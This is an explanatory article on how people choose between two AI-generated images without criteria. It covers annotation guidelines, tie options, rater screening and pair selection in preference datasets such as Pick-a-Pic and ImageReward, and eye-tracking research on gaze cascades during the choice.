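# How people choose between two AI-generated images when given no criteria

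## What an unguided image choice is

A text-to-image generator, such as DALL-E 2, Midjourney or Stable Diffusion, is a machine-learning model that produces a picture from a written description, called a prompt. To find out which of two generators, or two versions of one generator, makes better pictures, developers often show a person two images made from the same prompt and ask them to pick one. The choice is unguided if nobody has told the person what counts as better or how to weigh one quality against another. A choice made under written criteria, or under rules about which quality takes priority when two conflict, is guided.

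### Why one prompt gives many pictures

Many generators are diffusion models. In training, such a model receives images with random noise mixed in and learns to predict the noise. To make a new image, it starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time, with the prompt guiding each step. A randomly chosen number called the seed determines the starting noise, so a second run on the same prompt starts from different noise and produces a different image. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring and Steering Diffusion*, attribute mismatches between prompt and image to unfavorable starting noise and to mistakes midway through the noise removal that later steps fail to correct.

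Two images made from the same prompt with different seeds can differ in whether they show what the prompt asked for, as well as in framing and light. Li, Le and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Compositional Text-to-Image Generation with Reliable Random Seeds*, had Stable Diffusion 2.1 make 480 images from each of five seeds, using prompts that asked for four of some object, and used a second model to count the objects. The best seed gave the right number in 41.0% of images and the worst in 28.3%. For kinds of object not in the first test, the gap was wider, at 38.3% against 17.5%. Some seeds tend to spread objects across the picture, which leaves room for all four, while others crowd them into a corner, where some go missing.

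### A pair of mug pictures

In a pairwise choice, an annotator (anyone whose choice is recorded) sees a prompt and two images and picks one image. Many set-ups also allow a tie when neither image is clearly preferable. The two images may come from different models or from the same one. In the dataset behind *Learning Multi-dimensional Human Preference for Text-to-Image Generation* (2024), 80% of the pairs came from different models and 20% came from one model under different settings.

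Suppose two images are generated from the prompt "three red mugs on a wooden table". Image A is beautifully lit but shows four mugs, while Image B has flat lighting but shows three.

The mistake in A is realistic, at least for older systems. When the prompt asked for three objects, Stable Diffusion 2.1 got the number right in 43.3% of Li and colleagues' test images. *NumBench* (Wadhwa, Vatsa and colleagues, 2026) tested nine systems on prompts asking for 1 to 100 objects and scored the images from 0 to 1. A picture with four mugs instead of three would score about 0.67 if the software counted perfectly. With one kind of object in the prompt, the best commercial system scored below 0.75 for counts of 1 to 25, and all five commercial systems scored 0.16 or lower for counts of 76 to 100. These results show that systems still miscount, but they are a poor guide to how often the best current model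 would add a fourth mug, because three is near the easy end of the range and some of the commercial images date from early 2025.

### From a bare question to a rulebook

Which of two images an annotator chooses depends partly on the instructions they receive beforehand. These instructions can be placed on a scale.

In the least guided studies, people are asked only which image they prefer. Papadopoulos, Navaneethan and colleagues (2026), in *Gaze Patterns Predict Preference and Confidence in Pairwise AI Image Evaluation*, showed people a prompt and two images and tracked their eyes, but gave them no criteria. Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023), in *Pick-a-Pic*, built a web app whose users typed their own prompts and picked the result they preferred. Raters in *Offline Evaluation of Set-Based Text-to-Image Generation* (2024) were given a purpose but still no criteria. They imagined that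 they were choosing a designer's sketches to show to coworkers.

Some studies go further and give annotators a list of things to consider. *SIPO* (2025) asked them to choose the result that was "overall better", taking into account both the match with the text and the visual quality. *HPSv3* (Ma, Shui and colleagues, 2025) named aesthetics, similarity to the prompt and overall coherence, and deliberately set no fixed standard beyond that. *An Empirical Study and Analysis of Text-to-Image Generation* (2024) asked annotators to go by personal preference, and offered three criteria in case they were unsure how to form one. Annotators given such a list still have to decide for themselves how to weigh the criteria, such as whether good lighting in the mug image makes up for an extra mug.

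At the other end are rules for settling exactly that conflict. Under the guidelines of Wu, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Human Preference Score v2*, an image that is better in beauty and fidelity should win even if its rival matches the prompt better, which favors A. *Prompt Refinement with Image Pivot for Text-to-Image Generation* (2024) reused most of that wording but limited the rule to rivals that match "only slightly better", so the choice depends on whether one extra mug is a slight mismatch. *Prototypicality Bias Reveals Blindspots in Multimodal Evaluation Metrics* (2026) had annotators judge only how well each image matched the prompt, including counts, and disregard beauty unless the prompt required it, which favors B. The same person could therefore follow all three sets of instructions correctly and choose different winners.

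The phrase "human preference" doesn't indicate where a dataset lies on this scale, and many datasets described this way lie somewhere in the middle. Human Preference Dataset v3, from Ma and colleagues, comes with a list of considerations. The guidelines for the previous version, from Wu and colleagues, encourage personal preference but also set out principles for dilemmas. *ImageReward* (2023), whose subtitle also mentions human preferences, relies on written definitions of prompt match, fidelity and harmlessness, plus advice on trading them off. Anyone who treats the labels in these datasets as spontaneous taste is partly measuring the effect of the written guidance.

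### Why researchers ask for comparisons

Instead of picking one of two images, annotators could rate each image, say from 1 to 5, but people use such scales differently. One annotator might give a 3 to an image that another would give a 4, even if both think it equally good, so the average rating reflects the annotators' rating habits as well as the image's quality.

Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, measured how much this matters by having the same experts both compare and rate the same pictures. Fifteen experts, five for each of three genres, judged 150 Chinese paintings on five qualities such as composition and brush technique. Agreement, measured by Kendall's W (0 for no agreement, 1 for identical rankings), was 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for ratings. It was higher for comparisons in 14 of the 15 combinations of genre and quality. The experts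 made 45,900 comparisons and only 3,750 ratings, but the gap remained when the researchers equalised the number of judgments.

That is decent evidence for comparing rather than rating, though the paintings were made by people, not a generator. It is not evidence for leaving out criteria, because the experts always knew which quality they were judging. Comparisons also give only an order, so if A beats B, both may be excellent or both may be dreadful. Zhao and colleagues had to bring back some of the ratings to tie their rankings to the 1–5 scale. Even turning the picks into a score for each image requires a statistical model, very often the Bradley–Terry model.

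### Why some leave the criteria out

One reason to omit criteria is realism. People who use a generator for their own purposes do not work from a checklist, and Papadopoulos and colleagues omitted criteria to reflect annotation work in which evaluators rely on their own judgment. Kirstain and colleagues add that someone writing a prompt has an idea for an image, perhaps an incomplete one, and may leave out some of its details. Somebody who typed "three red mugs on a wooden table" may have wanted a cosy kitchen scene and written "three" without much thought. A criterion like "matches the prompt" would then count against the picture this person would have kept.

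Probably the best reason to give no criteria is to learn how much weight people give to different flaws. A researcher who wants to know how much people mind an extra mug compared with dull light cannot first tell them how much each should matter. The guidance in *ImageReward* ranks fidelity and harmlessness above prompt match for most tasks. This may well be sensible, particularly about harm, but votes collected under that rule cannot be evidence that people rank things in that order. An unranked list of considerations has a milder effect, but probably still has some, since an annotator who has just read "similarity to the prompt" seems more likely to count the mugs.

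Criteria also cost money. Wu and colleagues gave each labeler an orientation and then a test of ranking 300 groups of images, hired 61% of the candidates, and went on spot-testing them afterwards. The pipeline in *ImageReward* took months to design and build. Most of the saving from dropping criteria is in this kind of preparation, because the votes themselves still have to be paid for. In *Offline Evaluation of Set-Based Text-to-Image Generation*, where raters had a purpose but no checklist, each judgment took 106 seconds on average and cost about 0.50 US dollars, and every comparison needed three of them. (Those raters were comparing sets of images, which is slower than comparing two single ones.)

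### What a vote for A leaves out

The case for criteria starts from *ImageReward*'s claim that one person can easily tell which of two images they prefer, but a group working through a huge number of comparisons will hardly arrive at shared criteria without help. Without shared criteria, the annotators have only the label in common, and it doesn't record why they chose an image. Kuhlmann-Joergensen (2025), writing for the annotation company Rapidata in *Beyond Image Preferences*, objects that a preference label may not show whether the image won on style, realism or its match with the prompt.

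Take a vote for mug image A. Here are some of the ways it could have come about:

- The annotator liked the light and never counted the mugs.
- The annotator counted, saw four, and decided that the light was worth more than the right number.
- The annotator read "three" loosely, as "a few", and saw no mistake to forgive.
- B looked so flat that the annotator took it for a failed rendering, and A won by default.
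- The annotator had no real preference, found no button for a tie, and pressed the left arrow.

These annotators would behave quite differently on the next pair. The first might switch to B if someone pointed out the fourth mug. The second would not, though nine mugs might change their choice. The last would choose each image about half the time if shown the same pair twenty times. The dataset records "A preferred" for all of them. Papadopoulos and colleagues make the related point that confident deliberation and uncertain guesswork can produce an identical label.

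Collecting more votes does not help with this. Suppose 70 people in 100 choose A. Perhaps 70 did not count and the 30 who did all chose B, so nobody who noticed the error accepted it. Or perhaps all 100 counted, and 70 knowingly accepted the error for the better light. A thousand more votes would give a more precise estimate of the 70% but would not help distinguish between these explanations.

Asking more questions does help. *What Makes a Good Generated Image?* (2025) split the judgment into six parts: aesthetics, the number and location of things, style and colour, rendering artifacts, the shape of bodies and objects, and whether the relevant objects are present. For the mugs, A would win on aesthetics and B on number, and they would tie on the presence of objects because both pictures have red mugs and a table. Kuhlmann-Joergensen's dataset has separate 1–5 scores for style, coherence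 and prompt match. Its annotators also selected the words of the prompt that the image got wrong, which here would presumably be "three". To turn six answers into one choice, someone still has to decide how much each counts, and if the researcher decides, the result again depends on the researcher's weights.

The missing reason matters more once the votes are used for training. A reward model learns from human choices to give a score to a prompt and an image. If developers train one on votes like the one for A, then use its score as the training target for a generator, they adjust the generator to raise that score. The generator then moves towards whatever tends to go with winning, which may be warm light, the wrong number of objects, or both. Kirstain and colleagues saw something similar in the scoring model they trained on their users' choices. Compared with CLIP-H, an older model that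 measures how well an image fits a text, it often chose the more pleasing image, sometimes at the expense of faithfulness to the prompt. The votes don't show whether users knowingly chose to give up accuracy or simply hadn't checked for it.

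## Framing the question and choosing who answers

Anyone who collects image choices must first decide how to word the question, how many images to show at once, whether to accept a tie as an answer, who answers, and which pairs they see. Each of these decisions affects what the votes measure. Kirstain and colleagues gave annotators hardly any guidance when they built Pick-a-Pic, which makes it a good baseline for comparison with more heavily guided datasets.

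### How Pick-a-Pic works

A user types a prompt and the web app returns two images. The user picks one, or chooses a tie if they have no strong preference. The app then discards the rejected image, generates a new one from the same prompt and shows it against the winner. This continues until the user edits or clears the prompt.

The researchers recruited users on Twitter, Facebook, Discord and Reddit, relying on people who wanted to make pictures rather than on paid workers. Users had to log in with a Gmail or Discord account, and each could make at most 1,000 judgments, a cap the researchers raised from time to time. They banned people who made sexual or otherwise unsafe images, ran several copies of the app at once, or judged unreasonably fast. By the time of the paper, they had 968,965 judgments on 66,798 prompts from 6,394 users, about 150 per user.

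Kirstain and colleagues chose to show two images and allow ties after a pilot that compared four images without ties, two images without ties, and two images with ties. Two images with ties did best on both user engagement and agreement between raters. They give no figures, so the advantage could be large or small. They also did not test four images with ties, so the pilot provides little evidence about whether showing four images is itself a problem.

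### The wording

"Which image do you prefer?" is about the annotator's own taste. "Which image is better?" sounds more like a question with a right answer, and some people will probably reply with what they think others would approve of. The answer to "Which would you use?" depends on the use the annotator has in mind.

Wu, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Better Aligning Text-to-Image Models with Human Preference*, avoided the problem by collecting choices from the chat history of a Discord channel where people sent prompts to an image bot. The bot replied with several images, usually four, and a user could send one back for refinement. The researchers counted that image as the preferred one, which gave them 25,205 choices by 2,659 people. No survey wording influenced these choices, but users were picking the image most worth working on. Someone might send back the flat mug picture because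 they expect the bot to fix the light more easily than the number of mugs. If a user disliked all the images and gave up, there was no choice to count.

The guided datasets go much further, and the mug pair from the previous section shows how much the details matter. (A has the better light, and B has the right number of mugs.)

*ImageReward* has annotators rate each image from 1 to 7 for prompt match, fidelity and overall quality, and tick boxes for problems such as malformed bodies. After doing this for every image, they rank the images, and the software rejects any ranking that contradicts their ratings. The written guidance usually puts fidelity and harmlessness first, but an image should win if it clearly matches the text better and is only slightly worse on those. The guidance treats a wrong count as a prompt mismatch, such as a picture with many little girls where the prompt asked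 for one. Flat light is a slight fault at most, so B should probably win.

The guidelines for Human Preference Dataset v2 favor A, as the previous section explained, but Wu and colleagues also tell labelers to go by the prompt when two images are about equally attractive. If somebody brightened B, the correct label could change from A to B, even though the number of mugs in each picture would stay the same. The examples in the guidelines don't settle how much more attractive an image has to be to win when it follows the prompt less closely. For the prompt "A cat with two horns on its head", the labeler should prefer a cat with elf ears instead of horns, but the other image is blurry and has severe structural faults, which are much worse than B's dull light.

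*Learning Multi-dimensional Human Preference for Text-to-Image Generation* has annotators score images from 1 to 5 on aesthetics, detail, prompt match (which includes quantity) and overall quality. A would win on aesthetics and B on prompt match, and the annotator would combine these with "subjective preferences" to reach an overall score. That score is still fairly open, but having to score quantity on the same screen makes the annotator less likely to overlook the fourth mug.

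For Human Preference Dataset v3, Ma and colleagues ask annotators to weigh fineness of detail, artistry, aesthetics and other qualities, and then choose the image they prefer. They add the tip "do not only consider the text and image correlation". This tip favors A, because B's only advantage is that it has the right number of mugs. An annotator may still choose B, but not for that reason alone. The looser list of criteria in the paper's main text would leave the choice open. An audit therefore benefits from finding the exact text that annotators saw, because a summary can favor a different image.

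| Instructions | Likely choice | What could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Kirstain and colleagues | Whichever image the prompt's author likes | Anything the author cares about |
| *ImageReward* | B | Treating one extra mug as a minor mismatch |
| Wu and colleagues (version 2) | A | A smaller difference in lighting |
| *Learning Multi-dimensional Human Preference* | A on aesthetics, B on prompt match, overall open | The annotator's own weights |
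| Ma and colleagues | A | B being better in some other way too |

### How many images to show

Showing people more than two images at once yields several comparisons per answer instead of one. Someone who picks the best of four prefers it to the other three, but hasn't said how those three compare. Someone who ranks all four orders six pairs, and a ranking of *k* images without ties orders *k*(*k* − 1)/2.

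Large datasets get their size from rankings that are split into pairs. For the training part of their second dataset, Wu and colleagues had one annotator rank each of 107,515 groups of four images, which produced 645,090 comparisons. The six comparisons from each group come from one ranking rather than six separate choices. If an annotator places A above B and B above C, the dataset will also record that A beat C, even if the annotator never compared those two directly. A ranking also cannot record circular preferences, in which someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. People may well have such preferences when they use different criteria for different pairs, for example counting mugs in one and looking at the light in another. A researcher who wants to know how often this happens has to show the pairs separately.

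The layout of the ranking screen can also affect the rankings. In *ImageReward*, annotators drag four to nine images into five slots, each of which holds at most two. With nine images, four slots must hold two each, so annotators have to declare four ties even if they have a clear order in mind.

### Whether to allow ties

Suppose 100 people see the mug pair, and 45 prefer A, 15 prefer B and 40 don't care. A tie button lets the researcher see that split. Without one, the 40 have to pick an image. If they pick at random, A gets about 65 votes and B about 35, which looks like a moderate preference for A across the whole group.

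The vote count is even more misleading if people with no preference tend to press the left button. Suppose 45 people prefer A and 40 have no preference. If all 40 press left, A gets 85 votes when it is on the left and 45 when it is on the right. Putting each image on a random side brings A's average back to 65, so the bias no longer favors either image. But we still can't tell from the votes that 40 people had no preference.

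The case against a tie button is that annotators may press it when five more seconds of looking would have given them a preference. A tie is also ambiguous, since it can mean that both images are good, that both are bad, or that the annotator can't decide. Under *ImageReward*'s guidelines, annotators should also mark a tie if two images are harmful in different ways and it isn't clear which would do more harm.

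Ties can also arise without anyone choosing them. *Learning Multi-dimensional Human Preference* converts 1–5 scores into preferences and treats equal scores as ties, so an annotator who likes A a little more but gives both images a 4 has recorded a tie. Ma and colleagues, by contrast, required annotators to select one image. A dataset may therefore contain no ties only because annotators had no way to record them.

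A tie button seems right for an unguided study, because the aim is to learn what people prefer, and many people will have no preference between the images in some pairs.

### Who answers

**Prompt authors.** Only the author knows what a prompt left out. Kirstain and colleagues tested how well outsiders could guess which image the author had chosen. Their friends and colleagues scored 68.0, against 56.8 for random guessing, on a scale that gives half a point when either the guess or the author's answer is a tie, but not both. The researchers attribute the difficulty to outsiders not knowing the author's context and idea.

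That is plausible, but authors may also be inconsistent. If an author would choose differently on a second look, nobody could predict the choice reliably, however well they understood the author. Pick-a-Pic can't distinguish these explanations, because the rejected image disappears after each vote and authors don't normally see the same pair again. Each prompt also usually has only one author, so the dataset can't show what share of authors would have chosen A.

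**Arena visitors.** An arena is a public website that ranks models by having visitors vote between anonymous outputs from two of them. Arena and Artificial Analysis both run such rankings for image generators. If visitors type their own prompts, they are authors, like Pick-a-Pic users, although many may be testing the models rather than trying to get a picture they want. Someone who types "three red mugs" to see whether a model can count will almost always choose the image with the right number of mugs. If the site supplies the prompt, the visitor is an outsider and may barely read it. Interpreting the ranking therefore requires knowing who wrote the prompts and why, and whether visitors could vote for a tie or reject both images. Sites can change their voting pages at any time, so anyone who uses arena votes as data should also save a dated copy of the page.

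**Paid raters.** Paying people makes it possible to collect many judgments of the same pair. Wu and colleagues had ten people rank each group of images in their test set, and Ma and colleagues collected 9 to 19 judgments per pair. But these raters are judging images made from other people's prompts, and sometimes from prompts rewritten by a model. Wu and colleagues had ChatGPT rewrite prompts from a public collection to remove contradictory style words before they generated images. ChatGPT reduced a request for the goddess Isis as a Renaissance oil painting, in the style of two named artists, to "a regal depiction of the Egyptian goddess Isis". The new prompt is easier to judge images against, but it no longer represents what any user requested.

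Paid raters also have a reason to work fast. Ma and colleagues report average response times of 9.56 and 5.74 seconds for two example pairs. The quickest answer took 0.945 seconds, which is hardly enough time to read a prompt and compare two images.

Some datasets mix paid raters with users of image generators. Human Preference Dataset v3 includes both paid judgments and choices that Midjourney users made among images from their own prompts. Both kinds of choice are recorded as "preferred" labels, although only the paid raters had annotation guidelines.

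### What an entry test does to taste

Most paid projects screen their raters. *ImageReward* tested candidates and rejected those who agreed too little with the researchers and with the other annotators. *Learning Multi-dimensional Human Preference* started with a team of 210 and disqualified members who disagreed strongly with the majority in a trial round, leaving 198.

Ma and colleagues had 20 professional artists label 600 pairs. Each candidate then judged 20 random pairs from this set and had to match the reference answer on at least 16. Assuming that a candidate has the same chance of matching on every pair, it's easy to work out how likely they are to pass:

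| Chance of matching on each pair | Chance of passing |
|---|---|
| 50% (pure guessing) | 0.6% |
| 60% | 5% |
| 70% | 24% |
| 80% | 63% |
| 90% | 96% |

The test is very good at keeping out people who press buttons at random, but it also keeps out careful people whose taste differs from the artists', because a score of 12 out of 20 could come from either.

To see how this affects the votes, suppose, with made-up numbers, that half of all candidates care most about light and match the artists on 90% of pairs, while the other half care most about getting the prompt right and match on 60%. After the test, about 95% of the people admitted are from the first group. If the first group always chooses A in the mug pair and the second always chooses B, screening raises A's share of the votes from 50% to about 95%. It also raises the chance that two random raters agree from 50% to about 90%, so the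 dataset looks much more reliable even though nobody has changed their mind or become more careful.

The artists did not all agree with each other either. Ma and colleagues report 80% convergence among them. If this means a typical artist sided with the majority on 80% of pairs, that artist would fail the entry test more than a third of the time.

Wu and colleagues also compared candidates' rankings with those of their quality checkers, but they could still hire someone with a low score who explained their decisions adequately. This gentler screen helps separate unusual taste from carelessness, although it favors people who are good at explaining themselves. For unguided choices, testing only for attention would be safer.

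### Which pairs people see

Choosing between images from two generators of very different quality is usually easy, and most people will choose the same one. Wu and colleagues found lower agreement for pairs of models with similar quality. A researcher with a dataset full of easy pairs therefore learns mostly that people dislike bad images, and less about how they trade off light against the number of mugs. Studying such trade-offs requires pairs in which each image is better in some way, and these are more likely to come from similar generators, or from one generator with two seeds.

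Unusually, Pick-a-Pic keeps the winning image on the screen for the next comparison, so successive votes are dependent. If A beats B, the app replaces B with a new image, C, and the user sees A against C only because A won the previous vote. The user never compares B with C, so the dataset doesn't record which of those two they prefer.

The effect grows as the user keeps voting. The following calculation assumes that the user has stable taste and never declares a tie, and that every new image comes from the same generator. In the first vote, each image has a 1 in 2 chance of winning. In the second, the image that stayed is already the better of two, so the newcomer wins only if it is the best of three, a 1 in 3 chance. In vote number *n*, the newcomer's chance is 1/(*n* + 1). Over 15 votes, a newcomer replaces the previous winner 1/3 + 1/4 + … + 1/16, or about 1.9, times on average. The 15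 votes therefore produce only about three different winning images.

Real users will depart from this. They may get bored with a picture they have seen six times, grow attached to it, or notice the fourth mug only in the third round. But one lucky image can still bring its generator ten wins in a row, and an analyst who treats these as ten independent pieces of evidence will be too confident about which generator is better.

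Votes in Pick-a-Pic are concentrated on a small share of the prompts. Wu and colleagues found that prompts appearing more than 50 times made up 4.7% of the distinct prompts but 34.9% of the examples. To account for this, Kirstain and colleagues built their test set from one example for each of 500 prompts, all by different users. In training, they gave less weight to each vote on a frequent prompt. An analyst who wants independent pairs could also keep only the first vote on each prompt, ideally with one prompt per user.

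Ma and colleagues trained their scoring model only on the paid comparisons where confidence in the majority's answer exceeded 95%. If 70% of raters chose mug image A and 30% chose B, the pair would very likely be dropped. This filtering would leave cleaner labels but remove many of the cases where people disagree about what matters.

### A small unguided study

Here is one way to put these decisions together, for a study with 30 participants:

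- **Prompts.** Ask each person to write four prompts for pictures they would actually like to have. This gives 120 prompts with known authors.
- **Pairs.** Generate two images for each prompt, at the same size. For half of each person's prompts, use one generator with two seeds, and for the other half use two generators. Never put an image in more than one pair.
- **Question.** Show the prompt above the images and ask, "Which of these two images do you prefer?" The buttons are "Left image", "Right image" and "No preference". If someone asks what they should look for, the answer is "Whatever matters to you."
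- **Sides.** Have the computer choose the sides at random for each person and pair.
- **Annotators.** Show each pair to its author and to five other participants. Each person then judges 4 of their own pairs and 20 of other people's.
- **Repeats.** Later in the session, show each person three of their own pairs and three of the others again, with the sides swapped.
- **Attention.** Include one pair in which one image is a plain grey square. Decide in advance what to do about people who choose the square, and don't exclude anyone for unusual taste.
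- **Records.** Save the exact wording, the prompt and its author, the generators and seeds, the sides, the order of the pairs, the answer and the response time.

Each person makes 31 judgments. At the speed of the raters in Ma and colleagues' examples, this takes three to five minutes, plus the time to write the prompts.

Swapping the sides makes the repeats more informative. Someone who chooses the same image both times probably has a real preference. Pressing the same button both times means choosing a different image, and if this happens often, many of the votes are habit or guesswork. There are 90 repeats of people's own pairs, so if people choose the same image in 80% of them, the margin of error is about eight percentage points either way, or somewhat more because each person contributes three repeats.

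The repeats also help answer the question Pick-a-Pic left open. If authors are consistent but outsiders still can't match their choices, the authors are probably using something that isn't in the prompt. If authors often contradict themselves, their own uncertainty explains at least part of the mismatch.

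## What people look at while they decide

An eye tracker can record where on a screen people look in the seconds before they vote. Papadopoulos and colleagues at Columbia University used one in their study of unguided choices.

### The Columbia experiment

Thirty people made 60 choices each, 1,800 in all, from a pool of 150 image pairs. In each trial, a cross appeared for two seconds, followed by the prompt and both images together. Participants pressed the left or right arrow key to choose, with no time limit and no option to declare a tie, then rated their confidence as low, medium or high.

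The researchers took 100 pairs from two existing preference datasets and made 50 more from long prompts about daily life, keeping the two best outputs for each prompt. They used only photorealistic scenes and excluded pairs with severe artifacts. This left mostly closely matched pairs, which suit a study of how preferences form, but the results may not apply to anime portraits or images with mangled hands. The participants were also young (24.7 years old on average), and the researchers encouraged them to evaluate each pair carefully. Participants took 11.0 seconds per choice on average, longer than the paid raters in Ma and colleagues' two examples.

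People look at a picture in quick jumps separated by brief rests called fixations. This study counted a fixation when a person's gaze stayed within about one degree of visual angle (roughly a centimetre on the screen) for at least 100 milliseconds. The dwell time on an image is the total length of the fixations on it. Dwell time averaged 2.30 seconds on the image participants chose and 2.13 seconds on the other. The difference was small but fairly consistent from person to person.

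Those two figures add up to only 4.43 of the 11 seconds. Blinks and eye jumps account for some of the rest, and reading the prompt probably accounts for much of it. The researchers tracked gaze on the prompt, but they don't report how long people looked at it or how often they went back to it. Those measurements would be useful for pairs like the mugs, because someone who looks from the mugs back to the word "three" is probably counting.

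### The gaze cascade

In *Gaze bias both reflects and influences preference* (2003), Shimojo, Simion and colleagues showed people pairs of faces and asked which was more attractive. People looked at both faces about equally at first, then gradually looked more at the one they went on to choose. The researchers named this the gaze cascade. It was weaker when people had to pick the rounder face, although only five people took part in each version of the task.

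They explained this as a feedback loop. We look longer at things we like, and looking at them makes us like them more, so a slight preference for one face grows until we choose that face.

Papadopoulos and colleagues found the same pattern with generated images. They aligned all the trials at the key press and calculated what share of image-viewing time went to the chosen image at each moment in the four seconds before it. The share stayed near 50% until about one second before the key press, then climbed to about 80%. Nearly all 30 participants showed the shift, though its size varied a lot.

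### Guessing the vote from the eyes

The researchers then tested how well gaze predicted which image someone would choose. They fitted a statistical model to data from some participants and tested it on others. Using only the location of the last fixation, the model was right 76% of the time. Using all 23 gaze measurements did not improve accuracy (75.1%). Without the last fixation, accuracy fell to 67.6%, plus or minus about six points.

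The 76% is less impressive than it looks, because the last fixation may come after the decision. Zylberberg, Krajbich and Shadlen (2026) point out in *Behavioral signatures of post-decisional attention in preferential choice* that eyes generally move faster than hands. Someone could choose an image, look at it, and press the key a moment later. An eye tracker would then record the decision slightly before the key press, without showing how the person reached it.

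To see how much this could explain, they built a model of snack choices in which gaze doesn't influence the decision, and the eyes move to the chosen snack about a third of a second after the person has decided. The model still produced a gaze cascade. In each trial the gaze jumps to the chosen snack, but the jump comes at different times before the key press, so averaging many trials gives a smooth rise. In the real snack data, people also became more likely to be looking at the chosen snack just after the key press, when they had already decided.

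Papadopoulos and colleagues take the remaining 67.6% as a sign that gaze favors the chosen image throughout the trial. But even without the location of the last fixation, dwell time and the number of fixations still include the last second of looking. Suppose the share of gaze on the chosen image rises steadily from 50% to 80% over that second. The chosen image then gets 65% of the viewing time and the other gets 35%, a difference of 0.30 seconds if people look only at the images. If they spend just 60% of the second on the images, the difference is 0.18 seconds, which would be enough to account for the 0.17-second difference over the whole trial.

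So the cascade alone could explain the extra dwell time, and perhaps much of the 67.6%. A better test would exclude the last second or so of each recording.

### Does looking create the preference?

If the feedback loop is real, making someone look longer at one option should make them like it more. Shimojo and colleagues tested this by showing two faces in turn on opposite sides of the screen, one for 900 milliseconds at a time and the other for 300. After six rounds, people preferred the longer-shown face 59.0% of the time. When both faces appeared in the middle of the screen, so that nobody had to shift their gaze, people preferred the longer-shown face 45.8% of the time, which was not significantly different from chance.

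*Facilitating animacy perception by manipulating stimuli exposure time* describes a later replication in which people preferred the face they were shown for longer 57.03% of the time. Longer viewing had no effect when they judged which face was rounder; they chose the face shown for longer 49.88% of the time. This is fairly good evidence that looking can influence a preference, at least between faces that people like about equally.

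Krajbich and colleagues gave the idea a mathematical form in 2010, in the attentional drift-diffusion model. They had noticed that people choosing between two snacks tended to pick the one they had looked at longer, even when they had given both the same rating, as *An uncertainty-based model of the effects of fixation on choice* recounts. In the model, a person gathers noisy evidence for each option until the total reaches a threshold for one of them. While they look at image A, each step of evidence is

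*d* × (value of A − *θ* × value of B) + noise.

When they look at B, the discount *θ* applies to A's value instead. The number *d* sets the speed. *θ* lies between 0 and 1, and at 1 it makes no difference where they look. Krajbich and colleagues estimated a *θ* of 0.3 from their snack data, so an option loses 70% of its value while they look at the other one.

Suppose someone values mug image A at 6 and B at 5. Ignoring *d* and the noise, looking at A adds 6 − 0.3 × 5 = 4.5 in A's favor, and looking at B adds 5 − 0.3 × 6 = 3.2 in B's favor. If they divide their time equally, A is ahead. If they spend 60% of it on B, B averages 0.6 × 3.2 = 1.92 and A averages 0.4 × 4.5 = 1.80, so they will tend to choose B even though they value it less.

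The formula also covers options people dislike. If B has a negative value, looking at it makes that value count more heavily against it. *Fixation patterns in simple choice reflect optimal information sampling* notes that people choose unpleasant items less often when they look at them longer. Someone might therefore look longer at an image with a grotesque hand and then choose the other one. The Columbia researchers could hardly have observed this, because they had removed such images.

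Zylberberg and colleagues, including Krajbich, who introduced the model, tested two more of its predictions on existing snack data. If looking boosts value, the last look should matter more when both snacks are appealing, since there is more value to boost, but they found that it didn't. People should also spend more extra time looking at the snack they choose when they had rated it lower, to make up for the lower rating. But the extra time was about the same whether or not the choice matched the ratings.

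The researchers' own model, in which gaze only follows the decision, also failed to fit some of the data. It does not explain why, when people looked back and forth only once or twice, a longer first look at a snack made them more likely to choose it. Combining the two models did not fit all the data either. The researchers conclude that gaze before a key press probably reflects both the process of deciding and its aftermath.

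There is also evidence that the cascade isn't specific to liking. According to *The effect of order of dwells on the first dwell gaze bias*, other researchers have found it in purely perceptual judgments, and even when people pick the item they do not want. People asked which picture contains three mugs would probably also end up looking at their answer. A cascade therefore can't show whether someone voted from taste or followed a rule.

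Steering people's attention typically moves their choices by about 2–4 percentage points from an even split, according to a meta-analysis cited by Zylberberg and colleagues. Ghaffari and Fiedler (2018), in *The Power of Attention*, found a smaller effect in moral choices and choices affecting other people. Showing participants the options in an order copied from earlier participants' gaze changed 1.19% of choices overall.

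In *Biasing moral decisions by exploiting the dynamics of eye gaze*, Pärnamets, Johansson and colleagues (2015) used software that chose a target answer to a moral question in advance, then used people's eye movements to time the request for a decision. This shifted people's answers towards the target. But *Decision-Making in the Human-Machine Interface* points out that the analysis left out the 16% of trials in which people never looked at both answers for long enough. On many of those trials, people had looked only at the answer they already preferred, so excluding those trials could make people seem easier to sway. In an adjusted replication, Newell and Le Pelley (2018) found no such bias in moral judgments.

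I think this suggests a small causal effect on image votes, which matters mainly when a pair is close. If standing out on the page gains an image three percentage points, a 50–50 pair becomes 53–47, but a 90–10 pair still has the same winner.

The page layout could make the effect larger. Caltech's *peripheral visual information affects choice* describes a food experiment in which the bias towards whatever people looked at longer was twice as strong when they could see only one item at a time. This is a good reason to show both images at once.

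### Left and right

In the Columbia votes, 50.1% of choices went to the left image and 49.9% to the right, so there was no overall lean towards either button. This balance is evidence about the participants, though the researchers attribute it to the design. Putting images on random sides can't produce an even split by itself, since someone who always presses left will do so wherever the images are. With 1,800 choices, an overall left-button habit of more than two or three points would probably have been visible.

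Opposite habits could still cancel each other out. The result also comes from people who took 11 seconds per choice, and hurried raters may behave differently.

People often look at the left option first. In the snack data used by Zylberberg and colleagues, the first look went left 74% of the time. *The Dynamics of Decision Making in Risky Choice* reports a similar bias in choices between gambles and attributes it to reading direction. The first look can have some effect on the choice. *Monkeys exhibit human-like gaze biases in economic decisions* found that monkeys chose as if the first option they looked at were worth about half a drop of juice more than it was.

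In the Columbia study, by contrast, the first fixation did not predict the vote, perhaps because participants had time to return to each image about three times. The snack data fit this explanation, since a longer first look predicted the choice in trials with two or three looks but not in trials with four or five. If that is right, a left-hand bias affects quick votes more than slow ones, and randomizing the sides is still worthwhile.

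### Signs of doubt

Participants reported high confidence in 28.0 of their 60 choices on average, medium in 22.1 and low in 9.9. Papadopoulos and colleagues combined the low- and medium-confidence choices into one "uncertain" group and tried to distinguish them from the high-confidence choices. They excluded one participant, who had reported high confidence in 59 of the 60 choices.

| What the model uses | Correct guesses | Chance of ranking a confident choice above an uncertain one |
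|---|---|---|
| Number of switches between the images | 66.1% | 70% |
| All gaze measurements | 62.4% | 67% |
| Response time | 58.1% | 66% |
| Nothing (always guess "uncertain") | 55.0% | 50% |

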